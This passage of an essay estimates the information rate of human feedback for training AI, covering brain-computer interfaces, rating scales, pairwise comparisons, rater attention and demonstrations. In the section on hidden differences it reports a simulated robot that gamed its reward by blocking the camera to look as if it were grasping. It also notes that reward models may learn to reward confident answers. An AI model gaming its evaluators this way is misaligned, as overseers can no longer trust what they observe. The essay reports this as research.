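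Zheng and Meister had partly allowed for this. They distinguish an "outer brain", which handles fast sensory and motor signals, from an "inner brain", which makes decisions using the few bits that matter at the moment. On that reading, the two sides disagree less about the facts than about whether 10 bits per second describes a whole human being, as Zheng and Meister often write, or only deliberate behaviour. Clicking, typing and dictating are deliberate, so the limit should apply to them. It may not apply to a person who guides a robot's arm by hand. If the robot is supposed to learn the exact path, it needs the fine adjustments that are excluded as noise when calculating the information rate of typing.

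Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* puts a number on the missing movement. Paradromics makes brain implants and has a commercial interest in the answer. It takes 14 major joint groups with 10 possible positions each, samples them 10 times a second, and gets

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 = 465 bits per second

This estimate is too high for the same reason that 48 bits per second is too high for typing. The formula treats the elbow's position as independent of the shoulder's position and of the elbow's own position a tenth of a second earlier. A careful count would probably still exceed 10 bits per second, but this calculation does not show by how much.

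Zheng and Meister consider another objection, that people may take in or think more than they can express. Some people are said to have photographic memory, but they should then win memory contests, and the table gives the winners' rates. A 1970 report described a person who seemed to memorise patterns of 10,000 dots at close to 100 bits per second, but no later study has supported it. The brain may also store far more than we notice. To examine this possibility, Zheng and Meister use an experiment in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes changed the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. If the kittens' brains learned perfectly that edges fall within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, they gained log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits.

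None of this rules out a fast stream of thought that never reaches behaviour, because every test needs a response that someone can score. Zheng and Meister use Twenty Questions to measure thought. A player who can think of any of a million things within a few seconds has chosen among about 2²⁰ options, which again gives 10 bits per second or less. But this counts only the final choice, not what the player considered before making it. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* provides better evidence for a limit in deciding. It estimates the capacity of the mental process that coordinates such decisions at 3 to 4 bits per second.

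The fingers and voice seem to limit output less. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, an interview from December 2024, Meister argued that they are not a tight bottleneck, because perception and movement run at similar rates. In blindfolded cubing, for instance, competitors spend about as long inspecting the cube as solving it. The rates match only roughly, since people read English three or four times as fast as a skilled typist types it. That leaves some room for faster output, but far less than a factor of a thousand.

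### Would a brain-computer interface widen the channel?

Elon Musk has presented his brain-implant company, Neuralink, as a way around slow human output. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," he said in an interview that Zheng and Meister quote. They predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that he could use a telephone instead of an implant. Paradromics, another brain-implant company, concedes in another article that the limit seems to undermine the idea that people are limited by the speed of their input and output.

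A better argument for a brain-computer interface (BCI) is that it could capture more of a rater's judgement than a click does, without the rater having to think faster. A click summarises a judgement that may have several parts, for example that an answer was funny, slightly insulting and probably wrong. A recording of the brain might pick up some of these reactions separately.

Suppose a rater's comparisons match the target 90% of the time, so that each carries 0.53 bits. Now suppose a recording shows which comparisons the rater was sure about. These make up half the total and match the target 99% of the time, while the other half match it 81% of the time. The answers are the same, but the learner can now give more weight to the reliable ones, which raises the average to 0.61 bits. The gain is small, and the rater could have provided much of it by pressing a key marked "not sure".

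*Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav's collection of arguments on both sides, describes more ambitious uses. An AI system could show a person possible outcomes, read from their brain how desirable each one seems, and look for ways to bring about the best. A person with an implant might also follow the system's reasoning in real time and notice when it goes wrong. Both proposals assume that someone can find and interpret the relevant brain signals, which may be the hardest part. A recorded reaction is only useful once a decoder has learned to distinguish, for example, disgust from surprise in that person.

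*Implicit mechanisms of intention* (Aflalo, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the posterior parietal cortex, a region involved in planning movement, encodes an intention to move before the person feels the urge to do so. An interface that reads this region could respond sooner. In the study, however, the early activity made the interface act at the wrong time, and the researchers had to design the decoder to correct for it.

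*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, July 2026) separates three quantities that people often call bandwidth: how much neural activity an interface can record, how many distinct brain states a computer can decode from it, and how much the person can select and confirm as their own expression. More electrodes directly increase only the first. A decoded word may be one of several the person was considering, and a decoded action may be one they were about to cancel. Jiang expects good early gains, because better recordings reduce errors and a computer that predicts the user's words can save them many selections. After that, Jiang expects the person's rate of choosing and confirming to matter more and more.

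Jiang's paper makes an argument and reports no new measurements. Part of the argument is that as mammals evolved, their brains grew several thousandfold in volume while their brain rhythms kept similar frequencies, perhaps because muscles did not become faster. This makes a very fast inner stream of intentions less likely, though Jiang accepts that only experiments can settle how fast it is. The requirement for confirmation matters less for training than for communication. A reward model could learn from a reaction that the rater never endorsed, if the reaction helped predict the target. But a rater may flinch at something they would approve of on reflection, and the model would then learn to predict the flinch instead of the considered judgment.

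Strasser's *Even Perfect Decoder-only BCIs will have less signal and precision*, a shorter and openly speculative essay, is more pessimistic. Strasser guesses that half an hour with a brain-computer interface would yield 100 to 1,000 useful bits about a person's tastes, compared with 18,000 at a steady 10 bits per second. The rest of the capacity would go to correcting errors, establishing what each signal refers to, and preventing stray thoughts from acting as commands. Muscle-based input avoids the last problem because idle thoughts don't press keys. The Atari raters' 0.28 recorded bits per second comes to about 500 bits in half an hour, without an implant.

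niplav adds that an interface would speed up interaction by a constant factor without making a new kind of supervision possible. If it makes people twice as fast, an AI system that becomes twice as fast cancels the gain. This is a good reason not to rely on implants for keeping up with AI systems. It is a weaker objection to using them to collect feedback, where getting twice as much from each rater would be useful.

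### Measured rates and error signals

The implants in published trials have been slower than healthy hands. Zheng and Meister cite a 2021 trial in which an implant decoded imagined handwriting at 90 characters per minute, or 1.5 bits per second, and a 2023 trial in which one decoded attempted speech at up to 62 words per minute. By their method, the speech rate is about 5 bits per second before subtracting errors. Companies can get much higher numbers for the same performance by using the usual bit-rate formula for such interfaces, which treats all options as equally likely. With 27 characters and no mistakes, that formula would give 7 bits per second for the handwriting implant.

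Devices that need no surgery can be slower still. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) tested a commercial interface on pointing tasks like those in the ISO standard. Throughput was 0.32 to 0.47 bits per second, compared with 4.78 to 6.37 for a mouse. Any of these devices may be a great improvement for someone who cannot move or speak, but switching to one would currently slow down a rater with working hands, at least for deliberate answers.

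*Error signals* may be more promising because they require no deliberate answer. When people notice a mistake, including a machine's, scalp electrodes can detect a characteristic response a fraction of a second later. Researchers have used this response in laboratory experiments to train robots and simulated agents while a person only watched. The system treats each detected error as a penalty, as if the person had pressed a "wrong" button.

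A calculation with invented but moderate numbers shows what such a signal could be worth. Suppose a robot makes a mistake in 20% of its actions, and the decoder classifies 80% of actions correctly, whether or not they were mistakes. The decoder then reports an error 32% of the time, and the information per action is

H(0.32) − H(0.8) = 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18 bits

where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. If the robot acts every two seconds, this is 0.09 bits per second. A person who pressed a button at every mistake, without ever slipping, would provide 0.72 bits per action, four times as much, but would have to keep responding.

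This kind of feedback is purely evaluative and misses any mistake the watcher doesn't notice. It therefore suits simple tasks with obvious errors. With a long chatbot answer, however, the rater may take a minute to find the error, and the decoder would have to work out which sentence caused the reaction.

### All of humanity and all language models

If each of the world's 8 billion people produced 50 bits per second, around the top of Zheng and Meister's range, their combined output would be 400 billion bits per second. A rough guess for language models is 10 million *tokens* (words or parts of words) per second. At a generous 10 bits per token, their output is 100 million bits per second, or one four-thousandth of the human total. The token count may well be too low already, because use is growing quickly.

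Both totals are loose upper bounds. People sleep, and they rarely work at their peak rate when awake. Adding up their rates also assumes that everyone's output is independent, but when sources overlap, their joint entropy is lower than the sum of their entropies. For example, a thousand people repeating the same news do not produce a thousand times as much information as one person. The overlap is probably greater for language models, since many copies of one model give similar answers to similar questions. Ten bits per token is also too high for ordinary English, where a token of about four characters carries roughly 4 bits. Someone who already had the model and the prompt could predict much of the answer and would only need to learn the random choices made during generation.

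Reading speed is a more useful comparison for human feedback. Ten million tokens per second is about 40 million characters per second. A person reads 28 to 45 characters per second, so roughly a million people would have to read around the clock to see all of it once, and giving feedback would take additional time.

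## Ratings and comparisons

After reading an answer, a rater still has to judge it and report the judgement. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down holds at most 1 bit. A score from 1 to 100 would hold log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, if all scores were equally likely, and typing a number takes hardly any longer than clicking a button. How much of that capacity holds information about the answer depends on how finely people can judge.

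### How finely people can judge

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, collected experiments in which people identified stimuli that differed in only one respect. In one of them, listeners heard a single tone and replied with the number assigned to it. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they made frequent mistakes. Going from 2 tones to 14 raised the information in the tones from 1 bit to 3.8. The mutual information between tones and replies levelled off at about 2.5 bits, which is what a listener would convey by sorting tones perfectly into six classes. Other senses gave similar results:

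| What people judged | Bits per judgement | Equivalent number of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness of a solution | 1.9 | 4 |
| Loudness of a tone | 2.3 | 5 |
| Pitch of a tone | 2.5 | 6 |
| Position of a pointer between two marks | 3.25 | 9 or 10 |

The limit averaged 2.6 bits across the stimuli Miller considered. Making the stimuli more distinct did not help much. Changing the range of pitches by a factor of about 20 barely affected the result, and people who can identify five high tones in one session and five low tones in another cannot identify all ten together. Listeners could take as long as they wanted, so this is a limit per judgement, not per second. People with absolute pitch can identify 50 or 60 tones, an exception Miller could not explain.

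The pointer experiment is the most relevant to rating scales. In one version, people could describe the pointer's position with any number from 0 to 100. In the other, they could only name positions that the experimenters were using. Both versions gave about 3.25 bits, so allowing more numbers did not increase the information in people's answers.

A short calculation shows where the missing bits go. Suppose a rater scores the same answer on many occasions, and the scores scatter in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. By the constant used for effective width in pointing tasks, this is as much uncertainty as an even spread over 4.133 × 5, or 20.7 points. If the rater's scores cover the whole scale evenly, each one carries

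log₂(100) − log₂(20.7) = 6.6 − 4.4 = 2.3 bits

The other 4.4 bits are noise in the rater's scores. A rater who scores nearly every answer between 60 and 90 conveys less than 2.3 bits, because the scores vary less.

Researchers have long disagreed about how many points a rating scale should have. According to Preston and Colman's *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (2000), Wendell Garner suggested in 1960 that a scale conveys the most information with more than 20 categories, while Green and Rao found in 1970 that six or seven capture nearly all of it. Both can be right, because a finer scale loses less information to rounding, but the gain becomes very small once the steps are smaller than the inconsistency in the rater's own judgements. The maximum can therefore lie above 20 categories even if the last dozen add very little.

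Preston and Colman had 149 people, mostly students, rate a shop or restaurant on scales with 2 to 11 points and on a scale from 0 to 100. Most repeated the ratings one to three weeks later. The correlation between the two rounds was 0.86 to 0.89 for scales with two to four points, peaked at 0.94 for eight and nine points, and fell to 0.90 for the scale from 0 to 100. If opinions and errors both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.90 means that a score carries ½ log₂(1/(1 − 0.90)), or 1.7 bits, of information about the person's lasting opinion. A correlation of 0.94 gives 2.0 bits. *The effect of number of rating scale categories* reports a computer simulation of clinical ratings in which reliability also rose with the number of points, up to seven, and then stayed almost flat up to 100.

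People convey more information by judging more than one aspect of something than by judging one aspect more finely. People who identified both the pitch and the loudness of a tone conveyed 3.1 bits, which is more than the 2.5 for pitch alone but well below the 4.8 that two independent judgements would give. Locating a dot in a square conveyed 4.6 bits, compared with 3.25 for locating a pointer on a line. Separate scores for the accuracy and tone of a chatbot's answer should therefore convey more than a single score on a longer scale, but they require a second response.

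### Scores and sliders in robot training

Yu, Aronson and colleagues compared the two kinds of rating directly in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (2023). Ninety online workers watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers marked each clip as good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. Unknown to the workers, the last 100 clips were the same as the first 100, so the researchers could check how consistently each worker rated the same clip.

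People who chose between good and bad repeated their earlier answer 76.3% of the time. People who gave scores repeated the exact score 25.2% of the time, came within one point 58.2% of the time, and came within two points 77.7% of the time. Coming within two points can fairly be compared with repeating a good-or-bad answer, because random answers would do the first about 40% of the time if every score were used equally often, and the second about 50% of the time.

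These figures also suggest that a score carries roughly 1 bit of information out of a possible 3.5, or less if people used some scores more than others. They are consistent with a scatter of about 1.3 points per rating, which is equivalent to an even spread over about half of the 11-point scale.

Workers needed almost no more time to give the extra information. They took an average of 29 minutes and 56 seconds with scores and 29 minutes and 22 seconds with good or bad. But the learning system had trouble using the scores. People used the scale in different ways, and 74 of the 90 workers shifted their average score by more than about 10% between the two halves, even though both halves used the same clips. When Yu and colleagues trained robots on the raw scores, with 5 as the neutral point, the robots did slightly worse than those trained on good or bad.

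They then wrote a filter that sorts each person's scores into a positive and a negative group as they arrive, and weights each score by how far it lies from the middle of its group. Robots trained on the filtered scores earned 4.2 points more on average than those trained on feedback of only "good" or "bad", on a scale from −50 to 14. To extract the useful information in the scores, the learner needed a model of how each person used the scale.

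A slider can add the same kind of detail to a comparison. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) showed people two ways a robot could bring a drink to a customer. People moved a slider towards the one they preferred, and moved it further if their preference was stronger. The learning algorithm modelled a person's reward as a weighted sum of features such as speed and height, and estimated the weights. Simply choosing one option rules out every set of weights under which the other would be better, while a perfectly accurate slider position would rule out all but those that produce exactly the indicated gap in reward.

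In simulations with 20 questions, the slider improved the match between learned and true weights from 0.77 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Two studies with 18 and 14 people had more mixed results. Rewards learned from ten slider answers predicted people's later answers better than rewards learned from ten choices among "A", "B" and "about equal". However, people did not clearly prefer the resulting robot behaviour, and they found the slider slightly harder to use.

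The slider had 21 positions, so each answer could hold up to 4.4 bits. Based on pilot trials, however, Wilde and colleagues assumed that answers would scatter with a standard deviation of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is as much uncertainty as an even spread over 1.4 of the scale's 2 units, so most of the 4.4 bits must have been noise. The slider still helped the robot learn, which suggests that even a crude report of how much better an option is can be worth collecting.

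### What a comparison is worth

Most developers train on plain comparisons. Christiano and colleagues chose this method because, in some tasks, people found it easier to compare clips than to score them, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning. Comparisons are also less affected by shifting scales, since a rater who becomes stricter during the afternoon gives both answers lower scores but still prefers the same one.

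Their formula for turning choices into scores is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It is easiest to understand in terms of odds:

log [P(A over B) / P(B over A)] = r(A) − r(B)

Because only differences in reward matter, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If people prefer A to B by 3 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1, the model implies that they prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. A reward model can therefore put thousands of answers on one scale when raters have compared only a few of the possible pairs. Chess ratings rely on the same principle.

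To calculate how much one answer tells the learner, suppose that either option is equally likely to be better and that the rater picks the wrong one with probability p. The capacity of such a noisy binary answer is

C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An error rate of 25% leaves 0.19 bits, and one of 50% leaves nothing. Nobody can observe p directly, but agreement between raters provides an estimate. If two raters err independently and at the same rate, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

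agreement = (1 − p)² + p²

*How to scope an RLHF data program*, a guide from the rater supplier OpenTrain, cites agreement figures for InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained with human feedback in 2022. Raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 73% of the time, and raters in a separate group did so 77% of the time. Agreement of 73% implies that each rater errs about 16% of the time, so a comparison carries about 0.36 bits. At 77%, the error rate is 13% and a comparison carries 0.44 bits.

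Agreement can be a misleading measure of accuracy, because raters who both fall for a confident tone will agree without being right, and raters who want different things will disagree even if each reports their own preference perfectly. The information in each comparison also depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose that 46% of pairs have an obvious winner and raters toss a coin on the rest. They will again agree 73% of the time, but each now errs in 27% of comparisons. A learner that cannot tell the obvious pairs from the others gets 0.16 bits per comparison, while one that can gets 0.46. The 0.36 figure is therefore a reasonable middle estimate rather than a measurement.

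The same calculation works for the good-or-bad ratings of the robot arm. People who agree with themselves 76.3% of the time are giving a stray answer about 14% of the time, which leaves at most 0.42 bits. Dividing by the time each judgement takes gives these rates:

| Judgement | Bits | Seconds | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot clip, good or bad | 0.42 | 8.8 | 0.05 |
| Robot clip, scored from 0 to 10 | about 1 | 9.0 | 0.11 |
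| Pair of one- to two-second clips | up to 0.71 | 3–5 | 0.14–0.24 |
| Pair of chatbot answers | 0.36 | 60 (assumed) | 0.006 |

The robot-arm times include instructions and waiting for the clips to play. The figure of 0.71 bits per pair of clips is based on the error rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed. The minute for comparing chatbot answers is also an assumption, but a faster rater would make little difference, because reading two 150-word answers takes at least 33 seconds. That limits the rate to about 0.011 bits per second. A right-or-wrong verdict on a worked answer has the same weakness, since it holds at most 1 bit however long the answer is. Judgements people can make at a glance, as in rapid image labelling, avoid most of the reading time.

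OpenAI's 2017 backflip experiment shows that a low rate of feedback can be enough when the task is easy to judge. The evaluator gave about 900 answers in less than an hour. Over a full hour, that would be 0.25 recorded bits per second, or at most 0.18 bits per second about the target at the team's assumed error rate. The true rates may be slightly higher because the work took less than an hour. OpenAI staff also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less elegant backflip than the feedback did. The function is only a few lines long, but it was hard to work out which lines would describe a good backflip. The evaluator did not need to know this to recognise one on sight.

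Reward models can also learn from very noisy answers. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, reversed 30% of the choices in four public datasets of preferences between chatbot answers. Reward models trained on this data still reached 79% to 95% of their best accuracy. One might expect a much larger drop in accuracy, because if the original raters erred 16% of the time, reversing 30% of the choices would reduce the information per comparison from 0.36 bits to about 0.05.

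The gap probably arises because the datasets contain tens of thousands of comparisons, which gave the reward model more information than it needed, and because accuracy measures only whether the model prefers the right answer, not by how much. Shen and colleagues found that the predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as they added noise, which means the models kept the direction of people's preferences but lost much of their strength. They also found that a reward model trained on 10,000 comparisons from one dataset could beat one trained on 140,000 from another on a general test, so the relevance of the comparisons can matter more than their number.

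### Rankings and how developers collect preferences now

Since most of a rater's time goes on reading, it makes sense to get more from each answer they have read. One way is to have them rank several answers at once. There are K! possible orders of K answers, so a ranking carries at most

log₂(K!) bits

InstructGPT's raters ranked between 4 and 9 answers to each prompt. A ranking of 4 answers carries at most 4.6 bits, and a ranking of 9 at most 18.5. Developers usually split rankings into pairs. Nine answers make 36 pairs, but these carry fewer than 36 bits in total because some comparisons follow from others. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, then A is also above C.

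Nine answers of 150 words take 150 to 240 seconds to read, so a perfect ranking would give 0.08 to 0.12 bits per second, about four times the limit for single pairs. The advantage is smaller in practice because sorting takes time, people have to reread answers they have half forgotten, and neighbours in a ranking are often so similar that their order is close to random. Picking only the best of nine avoids most of the sorting but gives at most log₂(9), or 3.2 bits.

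Lambert's 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* describes how developers collect preferences. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers side by side. Image generators let people pick one of several pictures, and many products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Paid raters often use a graded scale, either five points with a tie in the middle or eight points with no tie, which Anthropic used for early Claude models. Developers also buy comparisons in batches. In Lambert's example of a contract worth about $500,000, the buyer throws away much of the first batches while the instructions are still changing.

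Almost all developers reduce the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. An answer on the eight-point scale can hold 3 bits, and this reduction keeps at most 1. The experiments on rating scales suggest that much of what is lost is noise, but probably not all of it, since both the robot-arm scores and the slider helped learning once the system modeled how people used them.

For some requirements, developers no longer need raters. If a prompt asks for an answer in lower case, a program can generate one answer with that instruction in the prompt and one without it, then check which complies. Raters can then spend their time on questions that a program can't settle.

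### Choosing the next question

A predictable answer adds few new bits, so a learner can consider many possible pairs and ask about the one whose answer is expected to add the most. This expected *information gain* is high only when the learner is unsure what the rater will say and the rater would be sure. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) shows why the rater's certainty matters with the example of a self-driving car learning how fast its owner likes to merge. The preferred speed could be anywhere from 20 to 30 miles per hour. Asking whether the owner prefers 24.9 or 25.1 would cut that range in half, but no person could tell the difference.

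In this example, suppose each mile per hour away from the ideal speed lowers the owner's reward by one unit, and the owner answers as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Asking about 24.9 and 25.1 gains 0.007 bits, because the owner picks the better speed only 55% of the time. Asking about 22 and 28 also splits the range at 25, but most owners would have a clear preference, so the gain is 0.76 bits, about a hundred times as much. Bıyık and colleagues also have the robot stop asking once the expected gain no longer justifies the time the person spends answering.

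In the slider simulations by Wilde and colleagues, choosing questions by information gain helped about as much as the slider did. After 20 questions, plain choices on random questions gave a match of 0.64 with the true weights. Adding the slider raised this to 0.75, choosing questions by information gain raised it to 0.77, and doing both raised it to 0.86.

Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, report a larger saving. They simulated raters comparing 100 items with hidden values and tried several ways of choosing the pairs. Their best method borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar scores. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairs analysed with the Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 to outperform it.

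This result may not hold for chatbots, because a reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, whereas the simulation only ranked a fixed list. The pairing rule is also a simplification, because it favours pairs whose predicted result is close to 50–50 even when the rater can't tell the items apart. It could therefore pick the question about 24.9 and 25.1.

### Close calls and hidden differences

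Raters may split evenly over two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because one is much better and they failed to notice why. The Bradley-Terry model gives the two answers similar scores in both cases. In one of OpenAI's early experiments, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators could not see the large difference between real and fake grasping until the team added thick white lines to the picture to show depth.

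Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, builds a model around this distinction. The log-odds that a rater chooses A over B are

η + β × Δ

Here Δ is how much better A is by the rater's own standards after full consideration. The multiplier β, which cannot be negative, measures how strongly that difference affects the choice. The term η covers anything that shifts the choice regardless of merit, such as a habit of picking the answer on the left. The formula comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people gather information only as long as it seems worth the effort. β is lower when the difference is harder to check.

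Suppose two answers differ by 0.2 and the rater gives them full attention, so β is 1. Two other answers differ by 4, but the difference is a false claim buried in a footnote, so β is 0.05. In both cases, β × Δ is 0.2 and raters pick the better answer 55% of the time, so a standard reward model would give the false claim only a small penalty.

Hidden differences also take more answers to detect. For small differences, the information in each answer is proportional to the square of β, so halving attention leaves a quarter of the information. When β × Δ is 0.2, Xing's lower bound shows that it takes at least 81 independent answers to identify the better option with 95% reliability. If raters gave the footnote their full attention, one answer would be enough, so ten careful comparisons can be more informative than hundreds of hasty ones.

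Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because C's faults are obvious next to B. The majority picks the better option in every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, the odds should multiply, so A should beat C about 92% of the time. No set of scores fits all three results, and the best-fitting scores rank B above A because B beats C so often.

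Xing also proves that more data or a larger reward model cannot separate Δ, β and η if the learner sees only people's choices. The strongest version of this result allows a different η for every pair, which gives almost any model enough freedom to fit any data. If raters never favoured answers for reasons unrelated to merit, η would be zero and majorities would still choose the better answer in each pair. The learner would then lose only the size of the difference. How serious the problem is therefore depends partly on the strength of this bias, which the theory does not determine.

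Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models without knowing which model wrote which. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero, and so must the log-odds around any longer loop. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, excluding ties, 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds broke this rule. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average, and would produce 4.2% or more less than 1% of the time.

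The test shows that no single score per model fits the votes exactly, but the misfit is only about 0.001 bits per comparison after a rough correction for noise. The result was weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. Inattention is only one possible cause. One model may be better at programming and another at poetry, and different voters may want different things, which would produce loops even if everyone paid full attention.

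This test would not detect the more worrying kind of inattention. If every voter favours confident answers to the same degree, the votes fit a single score perfectly, and the reward model learns to give confident answers higher scores.

### Response times and gaze

Choices alone don't show whether two options were nearly equal or the person missed a real difference, but the way people make them might. Xing examined an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a given angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so Xing knew the correct answers and didn't have to estimate errors from agreement.

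Each choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, similar to the 0.36 bits estimated for chatbot comparisons, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. At those speeds, the choices conveyed roughly 0.15 to 0.24 bits per second. People differed in how reliably they responded to the same difference, and the most sensitive participant was about six times as sensitive as the least.

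The experiment also tracked people's eyes. For the same pair of angles, looking at one bar for a second longer was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as one step of difference in angle. This could mean that looking at an option makes people favour it, or that people look longer at the option they are about to choose.

Response times provide only a tenth as much information as the choice itself, but they require no extra effort from the rater, and rating platforms usually record them already. *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) combines response times and attention durations with Bradley-Terry comparisons to help people make decisions with several criteria.

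Response times are less certain to expose hidden flaws in a chatbot's answers. The tilted bars were fully visible, so a slow response was a good sign that the comparison was close. With a chatbot's answers, a rater may respond quickly and confidently after missing a false claim, or slowly because there was more to read. Developers could test this by planting errors of known size in answers and recording how long raters take to compare them. A more direct remedy is to make the difference easier to see, as OpenAI did with its white lines. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow similarly showed raters evidence for its factual claims so that they had less to check themselves.

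## Demonstrations and corrections

Developers who see a thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer learn only that the rater disliked it. If the rater writes a better answer or strikes out a false sentence, the developers also learn what to change. But writing takes longer than clicking, so the extra information has to be worth the extra time.

### How much a written answer tells the model

A rater who writes a 150-word answer at 40 words per minute takes 3 minutes and 45 seconds. At Shannon's estimate of 1 bit per character, the answer's 750 characters carry 750 bits, or 3.3 bits per second. In the same time, a rater who needs a minute for each comparison would record fewer than 4 bits.

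A model that has read the question could have predicted much of that text. What it could not have predicted is the answer's *information content*:

information content = −log₂ P(answer given the question)

Here P is the probability that the model would have written exactly this answer. Language models write one token at a time, so the information content is a sum over tokens. A token that the model gave a probability of 1/2 adds 1 bit, and a token that it gave 1/1,000 adds about 10. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) treat the total as a description length, roughly the size of the shortest file from which someone with a copy of the model could rebuild the answer. If an average token has four characters and adds 2 bits, the rater's answer contains about 375 bits.

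Many of those bits carry no information about what the rater wants, because the rater would have been just as happy with thousands of other wordings. Typing errors are an extreme case. If the model gave a misspelling a probability of one in a million, the misspelling adds about 20 bits, although the rater did not intend it.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of the information in a written answer is about the target. If it were a tenth, that would be 37 bits, or 0.17 bits per second. Comparisons of chatbot answers carry about 0.006 bits per second about the target, or 1.4 bits in the 3 minutes and 45 seconds it takes to write an answer. The written answer therefore carries more than comparisons made in the same time if at least one bit in 280 is about the target, or one in 75 if the rater also spends ten minutes thinking.

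This calculation overstates the value of the written answer in one respect, because it assumes that the learner can tell which bits matter. A model that learns by imitation cannot, because training makes every token of the answer more likely, including the misspelling.

### A worked answer against a right-or-wrong verdict

The comparison is simpler for maths problems because they have right answers. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p, its *pass rate*. A teacher can either show the model the right answer or tell it whether its own attempt was right. If the problem has only one right answer and we ignore the working, showing the answer provides −log₂ p bits. Telling the model whether it was right provides H(p) bits on average, where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p.

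| Pass rate | Right answer (bits) | Verdict (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 1/8 | 3 | 0.54 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

A pass rate of 1/8 is like guessing among eight equally likely options. Giving the right answer provides 3 bits, because it singles out one of the eight. A verdict of "wrong" provides only 0.19 bits, because it is the result seven times in eight. A verdict of "right" comes one time in eight and provides 3 bits, so a verdict provides 0.54 bits on average. At a pass rate of 1/2 there might be just two options, in which case a verdict identifies the right answer as surely as being given it.

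Even at pass rates above 1/2, the right answer provides at least as much information on average as the verdict, because anyone who knows the right answer can work out the verdict. At a pass rate of 0.9, the formulas give 0.15 bits for the right answer and 0.47 for the verdict, but the first figure covers only the case in which the model's favourite answer is right, while the second is an average. If the model's confidence is justified, some other answer will be right one time in ten, and seeing it will provide at least 3.3 bits. Averaged over both cases, the right answer provides at least 0.47 bits.

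Verdicts can still provide more information per minute than written answers. At a pass rate of 1/8, the right answer provides 5.5 times as much information as a verdict, so checking attempts is more efficient if writing the answer takes the teacher more than 5.5 times as long as checking an attempt. At a pass rate of 1/1,000, the ratio is about 870, and writing the answer is almost always more efficient.

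This suggests using a few demonstrations for problems the model almost never solves and verdicts for the rest. Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026), in *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, combined automatic verdicts with only 128 randomly chosen demonstrations. On several benchmarks, their method matched methods that used a full dataset of demonstrations. They had to gradually reduce the weight of the demonstrations during training, because a model that sees the same 128 examples many times starts to overfit them.

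### Learning to reason with 13 numbers

Morris and colleagues tested how much a model has to store in order to learn from each kind of feedback. They took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion weights, and trained it on 7,500 maths word problems from a dataset called GSM8K. They froze all of the weights and let training adjust only a handful of new numbers, v₁ to vᵤ. Each weight matrix W in the network then became

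W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ) Vᵀ

The matrices U, Σ and V describe the main directions in which W already acts, and the matrices P are random and fixed. Because many parts of the network share the v's, a few numbers can shift the whole model. The update consists of 13 numbers of 16 bits each, for a total of 208 bits, or 26 bytes.

One group of models learned from demonstrations by imitating worked solutions, and the other learned from verdicts by reinforcement learning. In the second group, the model tried each problem four times, a program checked whether each final answer exactly matched the correct one, and training made the attempts that did better than the others more likely.

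| Numbers trained | Accuracy after verdicts | Accuracy after demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Models that learned from demonstrations needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same accuracy. The 13-number model could learn at most 208 bits from its problems, by the data-processing inequality, although three passes through the dataset involved about 90,000 verdicts.

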